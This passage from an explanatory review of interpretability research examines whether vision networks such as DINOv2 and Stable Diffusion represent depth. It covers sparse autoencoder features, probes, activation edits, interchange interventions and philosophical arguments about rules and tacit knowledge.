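Fur is the most active feature but has no importance for depth because its direction is perpendicular to the readout. In a patch where converging lines have strength 1 and fur has strength 0.5, the activation vector is (1.3, −0.4). The predicted depth is 4 × 1.3 − 3 × 0.4 = 4 metres, all of it from the lines. Setting the lines' strength to zero would lower the prediction by 4 metres, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline also gives the lines a score of 4. Fel and colleagues chose this measure partly because the main attribution methods agree when the readout is linear.

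An average contribution can still mislead. If the lines had strength 0.5 in every patch, they would add 2 metres to every prediction without helping to distinguish near patches from far ones. If the shadow had strength 1 in a tenth of the patches and 0 in the rest, it would account for every difference between predictions, yet its importance would be only 0.3. The measure gives higher scores to features that are strong everywhere because it multiplies by the activation, much as integrated gradients multiplies by the pixel value. It also describes what a probe uses, and the probe is not part of DINOv2.

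Where a feature is active can also be misleading, because it may depend on another part of the image. One of the most important features for recognising a rabbit in a photograph was active everywhere except on the rabbit. Fel and colleagues covered random parts of the photograph 8,000 times and found that this feature depended mainly on the rabbit. When the rabbit was hidden, the feature disappeared from the background. Similarly, a depth feature that is active on a wall may depend on the floor or a chair.

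The 50 most important features for separating the regions of an image all followed the outlines of objects. Marr placed edges in his first stage, but these features come from DINOv2's last layer. They may be closer to the contours in his 2.5D sketch, which mark jumps in depth, although they could also mark boundaries between objects without representing depth.

### Three families of depth features

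Fel and colleagues changed the images in five ways and recorded how the activation of each of the 100 most important features for depth responded. They applied a local median filter to suppress shadows, blurred the whole image to remove fine detail, kept only the fine detail to bring out lines, softened the image while keeping its contours, and warped it to distort perspective. They then placed features with similar responses close together on a two-dimensional map.

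The features formed three groups:

- Perspective features responded to warping and to the filter that kept fine detail. They were active on lines that converge with distance.
- Shadow features responded mainly to the median filter. They were active on cast shadows and gradual changes in light.
- Local texture features responded to blurring and to the median filter. They were active where fine detail changed abruptly, as it does between a sharp object and a blurred background.

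The group names are partly interpretation. A median filter removes fine texture as well as some shadows, and it affected two of the three groups. Fel and colleagues also used the images that most strongly activated each feature to decide what the groups had in common. Rendering the same scene with and without shadows would be a cleaner test. The groups also overlap, and in a later summary Fel and colleagues wrote that most of the features responded to a mixture of cues.

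The list doesn't include height in the picture, a familiar cue. The dictionary contained three features that were active throughout the dataset and indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. A "bottom" feature could support the rule that lower surfaces are closer. But four of the five changes leave every surface where it was in the picture, so this method could easily miss such a feature.

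The features that matter for depth also seem to occupy a small part of activation space. The top 100 were more similar to one another than random entries were, and fewer directions accounted for most of their variation. Zhou and colleagues likewise found small subspaces using probe weights. In a two-dimensional projection of the top 500, the depth features formed two clusters, whereas the classification features were widely scattered.

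Part of this pattern may come from how Fel and colleagues chose the features. Entries that align with the same readout should be somewhat more alike than random entries. A fairer comparison would use the top 100 entries for a random readout. Classification also needs a separate output for each of 1,000 categories, and Fel and colleagues acknowledge that this alone would draw on more features.

### Whether cues amount to depth

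A depth representation differs from a depth cue. Suppose one photograph shows the slanted wall from earlier with converging rows of bricks, and another shows it with plain plaster and a shadow. A feature that represents the wall's depth should have the same activation in both, but a perspective feature would respond to the first and a shadow feature to the second. Marr introduced the 2.5D sketch to combine such cues into one description of the surface.

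The experiments with altered images cannot settle whether DINOv2's features represent depth itself or only cues to depth, such as shadows. Removing the shadows would affect a feature that detects shadows, but it would also affect a depth feature if DINOv2 worked out depth from shadows. The features with mixed responses are better candidates for depth itself, though a feature could respond to both lines and shadows without tracking distance. A direct test would change the cue while keeping depth fixed, then change depth while keeping the cue fixed.

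As with earlier probing results, the probe might be the first place where the cues are combined. Since this probe is linear, it only adds up contributions from the features, and DINOv2 could itself represent depth as that total, spread over many features. But if later processing never computes the total, the network has the cues for a 2.5D sketch but doesn't combine them into one.

The dictionary also covers only one layer. A perspective feature in the output could have first appeared in the third layer or the last, and other information may have been available earlier and then faded. For example, Fel and colleagues found that a linear classifier could identify the positions of patches almost perfectly up to about layer 8 of 12, but not near the output, where only a rough two-dimensional code for position remained. If a detailed depth map faded similarly, a dictionary of output tokens would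 not reveal it. To look for Marr's sequence, researchers would need dictionaries for several layers and some way to match their entries.

### Testing for cues and building them in

*DepthCues* instead starts with cues known from human vision. Its probes must find the horizon (for height in the picture), match shadows to objects, detect whether something is partly hidden, locate the vanishing point, identify which of two objects is larger in reality, and identify the nearer of two regions on a textured plane. The textured images are randomly flipped so that probes can't rely on higher regions being farther away.

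Across 20 frozen networks, scores on these six cue tasks correlated closely with accuracy at estimating depth. Depth Anything V2, which had been trained on depth, scored highest overall, and DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion were in the top five. No network did consistently well on all six tasks. Further training on the cue tasks improved depth estimation. This is better evidence of a link than the correlation, since a generally better network might do well at everything.

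Recent networks trained on single views, a group that includes DINOv2, were weak at judging distance from texture in *DepthCues*. This is compatible with the texture family of features in DINOv2. The *DepthCues* task depends on a pattern that gradually becomes denser with distance, as on a tiled floor, whereas the DINOv2 features responded to abrupt changes in detail. A network could detect the edge of a blurred background and still be poor at judging the slant of a floor.

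Another option is to design the parts in advance. Abidin, Dimas and Iakovidis (2026), in *Self-Supervised Perceptually Interpretable Monocular Depth Estimation*, split each image into four components: red against green, blue against yellow, light against dark, and fine texture. Each component goes to its own network, which produces a complete map of inverse depth (1/depth). The final map is a weighted sum of the four:

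D = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + w₃D₃ + w₄D₄

The weights are fixed and add up to 1, so anyone can calculate exactly how much each component contributed. Removing the texture component changed the final map the most, especially around object boundaries.

On KITTI, the average error was 12.1 per cent of the true distance. When Abidin and colleagues trained a network on the texture component alone, the error was 12.6 per cent, and with the worst component, light against dark, it was 13.9 per cent. Monodepth2, an earlier network without separate components, had an error of 11.5 per cent. Separating the components therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, but the small differences in error also show how much the components overlap. The outline of a road that narrows with distance is visible in all four, so each network can use perspective. Abidin and colleagues say that the components are not complete depth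 cues.

This design guarantees four separable depth maps, whereas in DINOv2 researchers have to find any separation and may impose some of it themselves. But the design doesn't guarantee any separation within each of the four networks, so how the texture network gets from fine detail to depth is as unclear as in any other network.

### Whether the dictionary is the right one

The activations do not determine a unique dictionary. In the example with three features, the activation vector (1.3, −0.4) was one unit of converging lines plus half a unit of fur. With the entries (1, 0) and (0, −1) instead, it would be 1.3 units of the first plus 0.4 of the second. The predicted depth is still 4 metres, but the two entries' contributions change from 4 and 0 to 5.2 and −1.2. Both dictionaries reconstruct the vector exactly using two entries, so we cannot choose between them by accuracy or sparsity.

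Ordinary sparse autoencoders often learn different features each time researchers train them. Fel and colleagues addressed this by requiring every dictionary entry to be a weighted average of real activations, which makes the results much more repeatable. But repeatable results can still share the same bias. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show that each type of sparse autoencoder makes assumptions about how a network encodes concepts, and can miss concepts that do not fit them, such as those that need several dimensions. Switching to another type can reveal concepts that the first one hid.

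Depth may be hard to capture in a learned dictionary because it varies continuously. A dictionary might divide it into separate entries for near, middle and far surfaces, or spread it among features for particular kinds of scene. The absence of a single depth entry is therefore weak evidence that DINOv2 does not represent depth. Hindupur and colleagues designed an autoencoder that allows for concepts of different dimensions. Comparing its results with those of other types of autoencoder would show which depth features depend on the method.

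These objections matter more for Fel and colleagues' claims about the whole collection of features, such as that DINOv2 has three families of depth features, than for their claims about individual features. Another dictionary might divide the same activations into two families or five, but a direction in activation space that responds to converging lines does so whether or not another dictionary would include it.

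Fel and colleagues doubt that features are single directions. Their dictionary's entries were more alike than that theory predicts, and some formed opposite pairs, such as one for vertical lines and one for horizontal lines. They propose that each token is a sum of several mixtures, each drawn from its own set of landmark points. A patch on a rabbit might combine a mixture of animals, a mixture of positions and a mixture of foreground and background. As evidence, they report that about ten landmarks per image could reconstruct its tokens as accurately as the sparse autoencoder did. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

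A linear depth probe could succeed whether the network represents depth as a direction or with landmarks for "near" and "far". If it uses landmarks, a surface halfway between them lies on the line that joins them, and a weighted sum can measure how far along it is. Moving the activations further along that line, past "far", should keep increasing the represented distance if depth is a direction, but should produce activations that the network never normally has if "far" is a landmark.

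Even if the landmark theory is correct, the activations of one layer may not be enough to recover the separate mixtures. Simple shapes have the same problem. Adding every point of one shape to every point of another produces a new shape, and a regular hexagon can be made this way from either two triangles or three line segments, so the original shapes can't be identified from the hexagon alone. Fel and colleagues suggest that earlier layers and attention weights could supply the missing information, because they record how the network combined the mixtures.

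## Changing the depth representation to see whether the network uses it

A probe can read a property from a network's activations even if the property has no effect on the output. Suppose a network copies a wall's distance into a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero. A probe could read the distance perfectly, but changing the unit's value would not affect the output. The same problem arises in studies of the brain. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it.

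An intervention avoids this problem by measuring the effect on the network's own output. Image generators suit this test well because their output is a picture, in which a surface can visibly move closer or farther away.

### Editing depth in Stable Diffusion

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, ran this test on the first version of Stable Diffusion, which was trained without any depth data. They generated 1,000 pictures from text prompts, using 15 denoising steps, and kept 617 after removing corrupted, offensive and flat-looking ones. Because the depth of a generated scene can't be measured with a sensor, they estimated it with MiDaS. MiDaS gives relative inverse depth, so larger numbers mean nearer surfaces and the values are not in metres.

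They trained a separate linear probe for each denoising step at each of the network's 16 self-attention layers, where each location in the picture draws information from all the others. At the last step, the average RMSE was 0.47, compared with 0.95 at best for a network with random weights.

A probe on the denoising network could read the depth of the finished picture early in the process. By step 5, its RMSE was already 0.53, although a person would still see mostly noise. In one example, MiDaS could not recover the layout of a hotel room from the partly denoised picture until step 11. Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed version of the picture, which a separate network then turns into pixels. A probe on that separate network had an RMSE of 0.96 at step 5 and 0.84 at step 15, so the denoising network had made depth much easier to read than it was in the compressed picture.

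To test whether the network used this information, Chen and colleagues made five new depth maps for each of 371 test pictures. They shifted the original map both horizontally and vertically by 90 to 120 pixels, about a fifth of the picture's width, and filled the gaps with values from the map's edges. They then generated the picture again from the same prompt and the same starting noise. During the first three steps, they changed the activations of all the self-attention layers so that the probes would output the shifted map.

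They found the necessary changes with gradients, as in training, but adjusted the activations instead of the weights. Suppose one location has two activations, h = (0.5, 0.25), and the probe's weights are w = (0.6, 0.8). The probe reads an inverse depth of 0.5, or 2 metres if the units are 1/metres. The target is 0.25, or 4 metres. For small errors, the loss is half the squared error, ½(d̂ − d′)², where d̂ is the probe's reading and d′ is the target. Its gradient with respect to the activations is

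(d̂ − d′)w = 0.25 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.15, 0.2)

A step of size 0.5 against the gradient gives

h′ = (0.5, 0.25) − 0.5 × (0.15, 0.2) = (0.425, 0.15)

The probe now outputs 0.375, halfway to the target, and each further step halves the remaining error. The real procedure also adapted the step size for each activation and had to match a whole map at once.

MiDaS then estimated the depth of the 1,855 new pictures. The median RMSE between these estimates and the shifted maps was 0.63. If the edits had done nothing, the median would have been 1.02, the median difference between the shifted maps and the original ones. Some of the remaining error probably comes from the probes, which were already off by about 0.5 on unedited pictures.

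### Whether the edit changed only depth

Chen and colleagues compared their edit with no edit, but not with an equally large edit in random directions. Random disruption is still unlikely to explain the result, because it would have had to move each picture towards each of its five different target maps.

A more serious problem is that shifting a depth map also moves everything in it. If the map contains a chair, the edited map has the chair in a new place. The network could match the edited map by changing a representation of where objects are, without using their distance. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues trained probes to separate the main object from its background, and moved only the object's outline. This also worked. The median overlap between the requested outline and the object in the new picture was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.46 for the original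 picture.

They came closer to isolating depth by adding a second copy of an object to the depth map and gradually increasing its distance. A new object appeared in the right place and seemed to move farther away. But they had also shrunk the copy's outline in the target map, as perspective requires, so the edit again changed more than distance. They showed only a few hand-made examples. A cleaner test would keep every outline fixed and change only the distances inside it, for example by turning the slanted wall to face the camera.

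The results also depend heavily on MiDaS, which supplied the probes' training labels, the depth maps used to make the targets, and the final scores. If MiDaS predicts greater depth for blurred backgrounds, a probe could learn to detect blur, and the edit could add blur and still score well. Using a different depth network, or asking people which surfaces look closer, could provide an independent check.

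Finally, the edit may produce activations that the network never normally produces. In the worked example, suppose the second activation is always half the first. A real surface at 4 metres would then give (0.25, 0.125), but repeated gradient steps lead to (0.35, 0.05). The probe outputs 0.25 for both, but later layers may respond to them very differently. A successful edit of this kind would show that the edited activations can change the picture, but not that they normally do. The published examples still look like coherent scenes, which is mild evidence that the edits did not go far outside the normal range.

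### Measuring the effect with another probe

Some experiments change activations without measuring the network's output. Zhou and colleagues' subspace projections, for example, passed edited activations straight back to a fixed probe, so they tested the probe rather than the network. Other experiments let later layers process the edited activations but still measure the result with a probe.

Using the classifier described earlier, Sanghavi took 20 pairs of photographs with very different depths and replaced the part of one photograph's activations along the probe's depth direction with the corresponding part from the other. Probes at later layers then measured how much of the change remained. After a swap at layer 8, 76 per cent remained at layer 9 and 18 per cent at layer 12. After a swap at layer 1, only 12 per cent remained at layer 2. Sanghavi concluded that the network partly recomputes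 depth at each layer instead of just passing it on.

A simpler explanation is that each layer had its own probe, and the probes' directions may differ. Suppose the direction is (1, 0) at layer 8 and (0.76, 0.65) at layer 9. If the network passes a change of 1 along the first direction to layer 9 unaltered, the second probe measures a change of only 0.76. The results therefore don't show that the network recomputes depth, or whether it uses depth to classify images.

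*Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) describes a similar test on a vision-language model, which gives text answers to questions about pictures. The researchers pushed the activations along a probe's direction for one axis of 3D position, then used the probe to read the object's position again. They present the result as strong evidence that the model uses the direction. But the push was designed to change the probe's reading, so a change in the model's answers about the object's position would have been more convincing.

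### When the output does not follow the edit

Ding found a plane encoding the viewing direction in the image generator PixArt-α. Removing the variation within that plane at one layer raised a probe's error at the next layer from 7 to 37 degrees. Removing six other directions that carried at least as much variation raised it only to 9 degrees. Later layers therefore seem to get much of their information about viewing direction through the plane.

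But the edits during generation mentioned earlier turned the view by at most 7 degrees when Ding requested turns of 90 and 180 degrees. This result comes from only eight rendered images, because PixArt-α could not faithfully reproduce the other eight. Ding also adjusted the partly denoised picture along a probe's gradient. The probe's reading moved towards the target, but the two spheres in the scene only changed colour, or the picture broke down. The spheres took up 5 per cent of the compressed picture but received 42 per cent of the gradient. The floor and background, which mostly determine the perspective, received too little to change the view.

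This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues were more successful. They edited every location in the picture, whereas Ding edited a plane in the activations for the two objects. Information about a scene may be readable at an object even if the network relies mainly on other locations to draw the scene.

Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, showed models two objects and asked which was closer. In some rendered scenes, the closer object was higher in the picture, although closer objects are usually lower. Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly in only 42.8 per cent of these scenes, worse than guessing. A linear probe that compared the model's activations for the two objects gave the right order in 99 per cent of the same scenes. The researchers had trained the probe on scenes where neither height nor apparent size predicted depth, so it could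 not simply have relied on either cue.

Zou and Marttinen then strengthened whatever order the probe read. They moved the activations of the object it judged closer one way along the depth direction, and those of the other object the opposite way. The edit did not use the correct answer. These are the percentages of correct answers when height was misleading:

| Model | Rendered, before | Rendered, after | Photographs, before | Photographs, after |
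|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.8 | 71.4 | 75.0 | 80.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 7.4 | 47.0 | 46.5 | 61.8 |
| InternVL3-38B | 24.2 | 32.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 34.0 | 37.6 | 39.6 | 38.2 |

Random directions had almost no effect on Qwen3-VL-8B, and reversing the edit pushed its answers the other way, so its answers can depend on this direction specifically. It is less clear how much they depend on it without an edit. In the rendered scenes, the added vector was as long as an average activation vector, and the model's original answers were only weakly related to the probe's reading. In photographs, the answers already followed the reading before the edit, which is better evidence that the model normally uses the information. Gemma-4-12B showed little sign of using it in either setting.

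### Swapping activations between images

In an interchange intervention, researchers take the new activations from another image instead of calculating them from a probe. They first write down a simple algorithm that the network might follow and identify the activations that might hold one of its variables. They then run the network on a base image, replace those activations with the ones from a source image, and check whether the output matches what the algorithm would give if that variable had its value from the source image.

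Suppose the question is whether a cup or a chair is closer, and the proposed algorithm compares their depths. In the base image, the cup is at 1 metre and the chair at 3 metres. In the source image, the cup is at 5 metres but at the same height in the picture. After the swap, the algorithm compares 5 with 3 and answers "chair". A rival algorithm that compares heights in the picture would still answer "cup", so the network's answer is evidence about which algorithm it follows.

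Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of image pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree. If they agree for every possible swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that correctly predicts the effects of interventions. *PLOT* (2026) points out that high accuracy supports the match only for the pairs tested and does not prove an exact abstraction.

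*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) shows how swapping activations between runs can separate two variables. The researchers used one scene with a banana on the left and another with it on the right. They took the early activations for the word "banana" from the first scene and put them into a run on the second, where the instruction was to get an apple. The robot could then go for the banana on the right, so the early activations had transferred which object to reach for but not its location. Swaps at later layers transferred the location, but the researchers could not tell whether those layers held a coordinate or a plan for the arm's movement. A swap between images of near and far walls could similarly transfer something correlated with depth rather than depth itself.

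Swaps are less likely than gradient steps to produce unnatural activations. In the earlier example, a swap from a surface at 4 metres would insert (0.25, 0.125), which the network does produce. But researchers usually swap only part of a vector, and the resulting combination may still be unnatural, such as the depth of a distant cup with the apparent size of a near one.

### Edits that work through dormant pathways

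Swapping part of a vector can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units are (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The third unit carries the input to the output. The first has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero. Suppose x is the distance to a wall, 4 metres in the base image and 14 in the source. Replacing the third unit's base value with its source value changes the output from 4 to 14, as it should.

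Suppose the researcher now swaps along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which does not involve the third unit. The base activations are (4, 0, 4) and the source activations are (14, 0, 14), so their projections on v differ by 10/√2. The swap adds this difference times v, or (5, 5, 0), to the base activations, which gives (9, 5, 4). The output is 2 × 5 + 4 = 14, the same as if the researcher had found the right unit, because the swap has used variation in the first unit to activate the second, which is normally dormant.

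Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave something to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The researchers looked for directions that carried the order of the two names. Swapping activations along a direction inside one layer removed 47 per cent of the model's preference for the correct name. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, the figure fell to 14 per cent. Swapping all of the layer's internal activations did not reduce the preference, so the model was not using that layer for this information.

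A direction in the main vector that passes from layer to layer kept much more of its effect. Editing along it removed 141 per cent of the preference, reversing it on average, and still removed 128 per cent after a similar correction. Makelov and colleagues argue that edits to this main vector, the type Zou and Marttinen made, are less prone to the illusion. Still, Qwen's original answers were only weakly related to the probe's reading in rendered scenes, which is roughly what we would expect if the direction were mostly dormant.

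### Why the mapping must be limited

In most interchange experiments, researchers look for a variable in a linear subspace. If they allow any reversible mapping between the activations and the algorithm's variables, the test can become meaningless. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under certain conditions such a mapping exists between any network and any algorithm that performs the same task.

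The proof makes five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as digital images are. Each layer must give different activations for different inputs, so that no information is lost, and for every possible output, some activations at that layer must produce it. The order of the algorithm's steps must fit the order of the layers, and the network must solve the task.

The mapping can then work like a lookup table. Because every image has its own activations, the mapping can use them to identify the image and retrieve the values that the algorithm would compute for it, including depth. After a swap, it can look up what the algorithm would output and set the activations so that the network produces the same output. This procedure can work even if the network itself has not computed depth.

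A mapping like this could depend on memorised examples, and the proof does not guarantee that researchers could learn one that works on new inputs. But Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible mappings and tested them on new examples. Interchange accuracy exceeded 80 per cent for small networks with random weights on a task about whether pairs of inputs were equal. It reached 100 per cent for language models with random weights on a name-completion task like the one above, although these models could not do the task. With linear mappings, only the fully trained language model came close to a perfect match.

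With unrestricted mappings, researchers could match the same vision network both to an algorithm that computes depth before surface normals and to one that computes normals first. The usual restriction to linear subspaces avoids this, but it assumes that the network stores each variable in such a subspace. The activations need not vary linearly with depth, however. If one activation holds 1/depth, a linear probe for depth fits poorly, but swapping that activation between images still transfers the depth. Repeating the experiment on a network with random weights would also show whether the mapping is too flexible.

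### Changing the input instead

Researchers can change the input instead of searching for the right activations. Kotar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration*, did this with a network of 7 billion weights they had trained on about 3 million video clips. The network predicts missing patches of a video from any patches it receives and can also take a camera movement as input.

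To measure motion, they add a faint dot to one frame and find where the predictions for the next frame change most. To find objects, they copy a patch to a new position in the next frame and have the network predict the rest of that frame. Whatever moves with the patch counts as part of the same object.

For depth, they request the view after a small sideways camera movement. As in the camera-motion experiments, the shift in the image is proportional to 1/depth, so relative depth is

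z = b/d

where b is the camera movement and d is the shift in the image. If a cup shifts by 12 pixels and the wall behind it by 4, the wall is three times as far away.

An improved version reached a threshold accuracy of 87.3 per cent on NYUv2, compared with 85.7 per cent for IndoorDepth, a system that learns depth estimation without depth labels. No probe learned from depth labels, so this result cannot be due to a probe. The basic version, however, measures the shifts with a separate network trained on labelled motion, while the improved version predicts motion itself.

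The depth maps show that the network's predictions are consistent with surfaces at different distances, but not that any layer represents those distances. Kotar and colleagues supply the formula that turns shifts into depth, and the network may be able to produce the new view without first computing a depth map. As with integrated gradients, the method would give the same results for two networks with the same outputs, even if only one had a depth stage.

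Kotar and colleagues then added an intermediate stage by converting motion maps into extra tokens and continuing training, so that the network could predict motion first and then use it to predict the next frame. On YouTube videos, an error score for predicted frames fell from 307 to 173. This suggests that an intermediate representation can be useful, but the researchers chose this one and trained the network to produce it. They tested the procedure only with motion, and suggest that adding depth the same way could later make it possible to extract surface normals.

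### Deleting depth from a recognition network

For a network that only names objects, a natural test is to delete the depth information and measure whether recognition gets worse. No published study appears to have done this. Sanghavi's experiments come closest, but they measured the effect on probes instead of on the classifier's answers.

Researchers already use this kind of test, called amnesic probing, on language models, where they erase a property from the activations and measure performance on the model's main task. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares several ways to erase a property. With an older method, removing random directions hurt performance more than removing the property did in two out of three cases, so the researchers could not attribute the damage to the missing property. Two newer methods passed this check,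 and performance also recovered better with them when the researchers gave the erased property back to the model.

The same two checks would work for a vision classifier. Researchers could erase the depth subspace at a middle layer, run the remaining layers and compare the classifier's accuracy with its accuracy after erasing random directions. They could then give the network the measured depths to see whether accuracy recovers.

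A drop in accuracy could still be misleading if depth and object category are correlated. If most photographs show cups nearby and buildings far away, erasing depth also removes some of the information that distinguishes cups from buildings. Rendering every object at the same range of distances would prevent this. A sudden deletion can also disrupt later processing that does not normally need the deleted information. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts singing immediately, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover their song.

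If accuracy did not drop, the network might still normally use depth. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers disable parts of a network, later parts can partly compensate. Recognition may also not require depth in most photographs, because outline and texture are often enough. Objects seen from unusual angles would make a better test, because shading improved people's recognition most at those angles.

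## Whether the step from one stage to the next must be represented as a rule

The experiments described so far looked for activations that carry information about depth or surface orientation. Staged theories also describe how vision gets from one stage to the next, and many describe these steps as inferences that follow rules. If something counted as a stage only when a stored rule led from it to the next one, evidence about activations alone could not show that a network has Marr's stages. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether a stage requires such a rule, partly because they mean different things by "rule".

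### Vision as rule-governed inference

The arguments for rules and for stages both start from the problem that many different scenes could produce the same image. In *Vision Science* (1999), the psychologist Stephen Palmer argued that the visual system handles this ambiguity by making plausible assumptions about the world. Orlandi (2011), in *Embedded seeing-as*, calls this approach the Standard View. On this view, the system gets from one stage to the next by applying rules that contain its assumptions.

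Some of these rules concern how parts of an image group together. The philosopher Vincent Müller, drawing on work by Athanassios Raftopoulos, gives proximity, continuity and closure as examples. The proximity rule is that marks close together belong together. The continuity rule is that a line that disappears behind something carries on in the same direction, and the closure rule is that a contour with small gaps is a complete outline.

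Marr and Ellen Hildreth proposed a more technical rule in 1980. If brightness changes sharply at some point in a slightly blurred version of an image, and a heavily blurred version has a change with the same position and orientation, their rule treats both changes as effects of a single physical cause, such as the edge of a surface.

The psychologist Irvin Rock took the idea of inference more literally than most. Hatfield (2001), in *Perception as Unconscious Inference*, explains that Rock thought the visual system reasons unconsciously in an internal language, using the rules of predicate logic. For example, the first premise of a deduction could be the general rule that an object's width is roughly its distance multiplied by the angle it spans at the eye, in radians. The second premise would come from the current image, perhaps that a cup is 2 metres away and spans 0.05 radians (about 3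 degrees). The conclusion is that the cup is about 10 centimetres wide.

An illusion usually persists even when the viewer knows it is one. Rock therefore concluded that the visual system's rules and concepts are separate from a person's conscious knowledge.

Hatfield argues that a literal theory of this kind has to identify the premises, describe the mechanism that draws the conclusion, and explain how a conclusion becomes the experience of seeing a cup. It also has to credit the visual system with every concept in the premises.

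Colour vision shows how demanding this last requirement is. At each wavelength, the light that reaches the eye is

L = I × R

where I is the light falling on a surface and R is the share that the surface reflects. Some researchers describe the visual system as estimating R from incomplete knowledge of I. But people only developed the concept of a reflectance spectrum after Newton, hundreds of thousands of years after the species evolved its present colour vision. Hatfield concludes that "estimating" is a metaphor here, and that the system transforms information without reasoning about it. By the same argument, a network could output surface normals without having any concept of a perpendicular line.

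Following a rule is also not enough for inference. A computer keyboard produces a capital letter when someone holds the shift key and a lowercase letter otherwise, but it doesn't reason about letters. For Hatfield, inference requires states that express their content in a form the system can use as content, with concepts that connect to other concepts.

### Explicit, embodied and merely matched rules

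Systems that compute the same slope from the same depths can differ in how they relate to a rule. On the slanted wall from earlier, depth increases from 4 to 4.75 metres between two points one metre apart, so the slope is 0.75. A program, a single unit and a lookup table could all give this answer.

The program has an explicit rule, the stored line "subtract the left depth from the right depth", which its interpreter looks up and carries out.

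The unit has a weight of −1 on the left depth and a weight of 1 on the right depth:

s = −1 × z_left + 1 × z_right

A unit that subtracts one depth from another gives 0.75 for depths of 4 and 4.75 metres, and also for 14 and 14.75 metres. It has an embodied rule, because its two weights make it behave as if it were following the rule that a slope is a difference between depths, although nothing in the unit represents that rule explicitly.

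The lookup table lists a slope for every pair of depths. If depths range from 0 to 20 metres in steps of one centimetre, each depth has 2,001 possible values, so the table needs about four million entries. The table always gives the same answers as the unit, but it only matches the rule, because the entry for 4 and 4.75 is not used to find the answer for 14 and 14.75.

Matching a rule is a weak requirement because the same behaviour can match several rules. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) gives the example of a network that tells cats from dogs, whose answers may fit a rule about pointed and floppy ears as well as they fit a rule about slitted and round pupils. If a researcher tests slopes only on walls whose left edge is 4 metres away, subtracting the left depth from the right depth gives the same answers as subtracting 4. A wall with left and right depths of 14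 and 14.75 metres would separate the two rules, because the first gives 0.75 and the second gives 10.75.

More tests of this kind can rule out wrong rules, but they can't distinguish the unit from a complete lookup table. Intervening on the unit's weights or the table's entries can. Halving both of the unit's weights halves every slope it produces, so its answer for both example walls drops from 0.75 to 0.375. Changing the table's entry for 4 and 4.75 affects only that pair, so the answer for the far wall stays at 0.75.

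Editing the program's stored line would also change every answer, so this test does not distinguish an explicit rule from an embodied one. To show that a rule is explicit, a researcher would need to find a statement that the rest of the system reads. The program's interpreter could follow a different statement, such as "add the two depths", without being changed itself. The unit has no separate interpreter, so changing its rule means changing its weights.

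The philosopher Nicholas Shea draws a related distinction between content-specific and non-content-specific computation. The unit's weights produce slopes because of what its inputs stand for, whereas a general-purpose interpreter can apply stored instructions to depths, prices or temperatures. According to Shea, training gives a basic deep network a large set of dispositions to produce particular outputs for particular inputs. Such a network is closer to the unit than to the program.

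Some writers disagree over the word "explicit". Budding holds that neural networks lack explicit rules because their weights determine the processing and they don't consult a knowledge base. *Rules and Representations in the Classicism-Connectionism Debate*, a dissertation, rejects the common claim that networks lack explicit rules. The term is difficult partly because, as Budding acknowledges, a rule could also count as explicit if an observer could in principle find and describe it, however much work that took. In that sense, even the unit has an explicit rule. But the term then depends on what observers can discover, and it no longer distinguishes a system that reads a statement from one that doesn't.

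### Davies's test for tacit knowledge

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a test for whether a system embodies a rule. He called this "tacit knowledge" of the rule, though philosophers disagree about whether it is really knowledge. When a set of inputs and outputs fits a pattern, the system has tacit knowledge of the corresponding rule if it contains "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" in all of those cases.

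The unit passes because the same two weights produce every slope, which is why halving them had a general effect. The lookup table fails because it has a separate entry for each slope, so editing one had only a local effect.

A system can also have tacit knowledge of a narrow rule without having tacit knowledge of a broader one. Suppose a network has one unit for estimating the slopes of surfaces less than 10 metres away and another for surfaces farther away. Damaging the first unit would affect the network's slope estimate for a nearby wall but not for a distant one. The network would have tacit knowledge of two narrow rules but not of a general rule, because no single mechanism would explain all its slope estimates.

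Davies did not think that networks with distributed representations could have tacit knowledge. In these networks, each item corresponds to a pattern across many units, and the pattern changes with context. The activations for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differ from those in "a cup of coffee", so no single feature is present every time to trigger the same mechanism. In vision, the activations for a surface 4 metres away may also depend on whether it is brick or carpet.

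Budding replies that Davies's requirement is stricter than necessary. In a language model, words with similar meanings have similar but not identical activation vectors, and Budding argues that this similarity is enough for the model to process the words in the same way. As evidence, Budding describes an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The change carried over to differently worded questions. For instance, when the researchers asked about the walk to the tower, the model mentioned the Brandenburg Gate.

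Budding calls this evidence preliminary. We would expect editing a common mechanism to affect many related answers, but an edit with that effect could also work through a dormant pathway like the one Makelov and colleagues described. A stronger test would also disable the proposed mechanism and check whether all the related answers get worse.

Davies's strict requirement also groups almost every distributed network with lookup tables, which seems wrong. A network can produce sensible outputs for images it has never received, while a table has no output for a missing entry. If the network's activations vary with context but feed into the same weights, it is more like the unit than the table.

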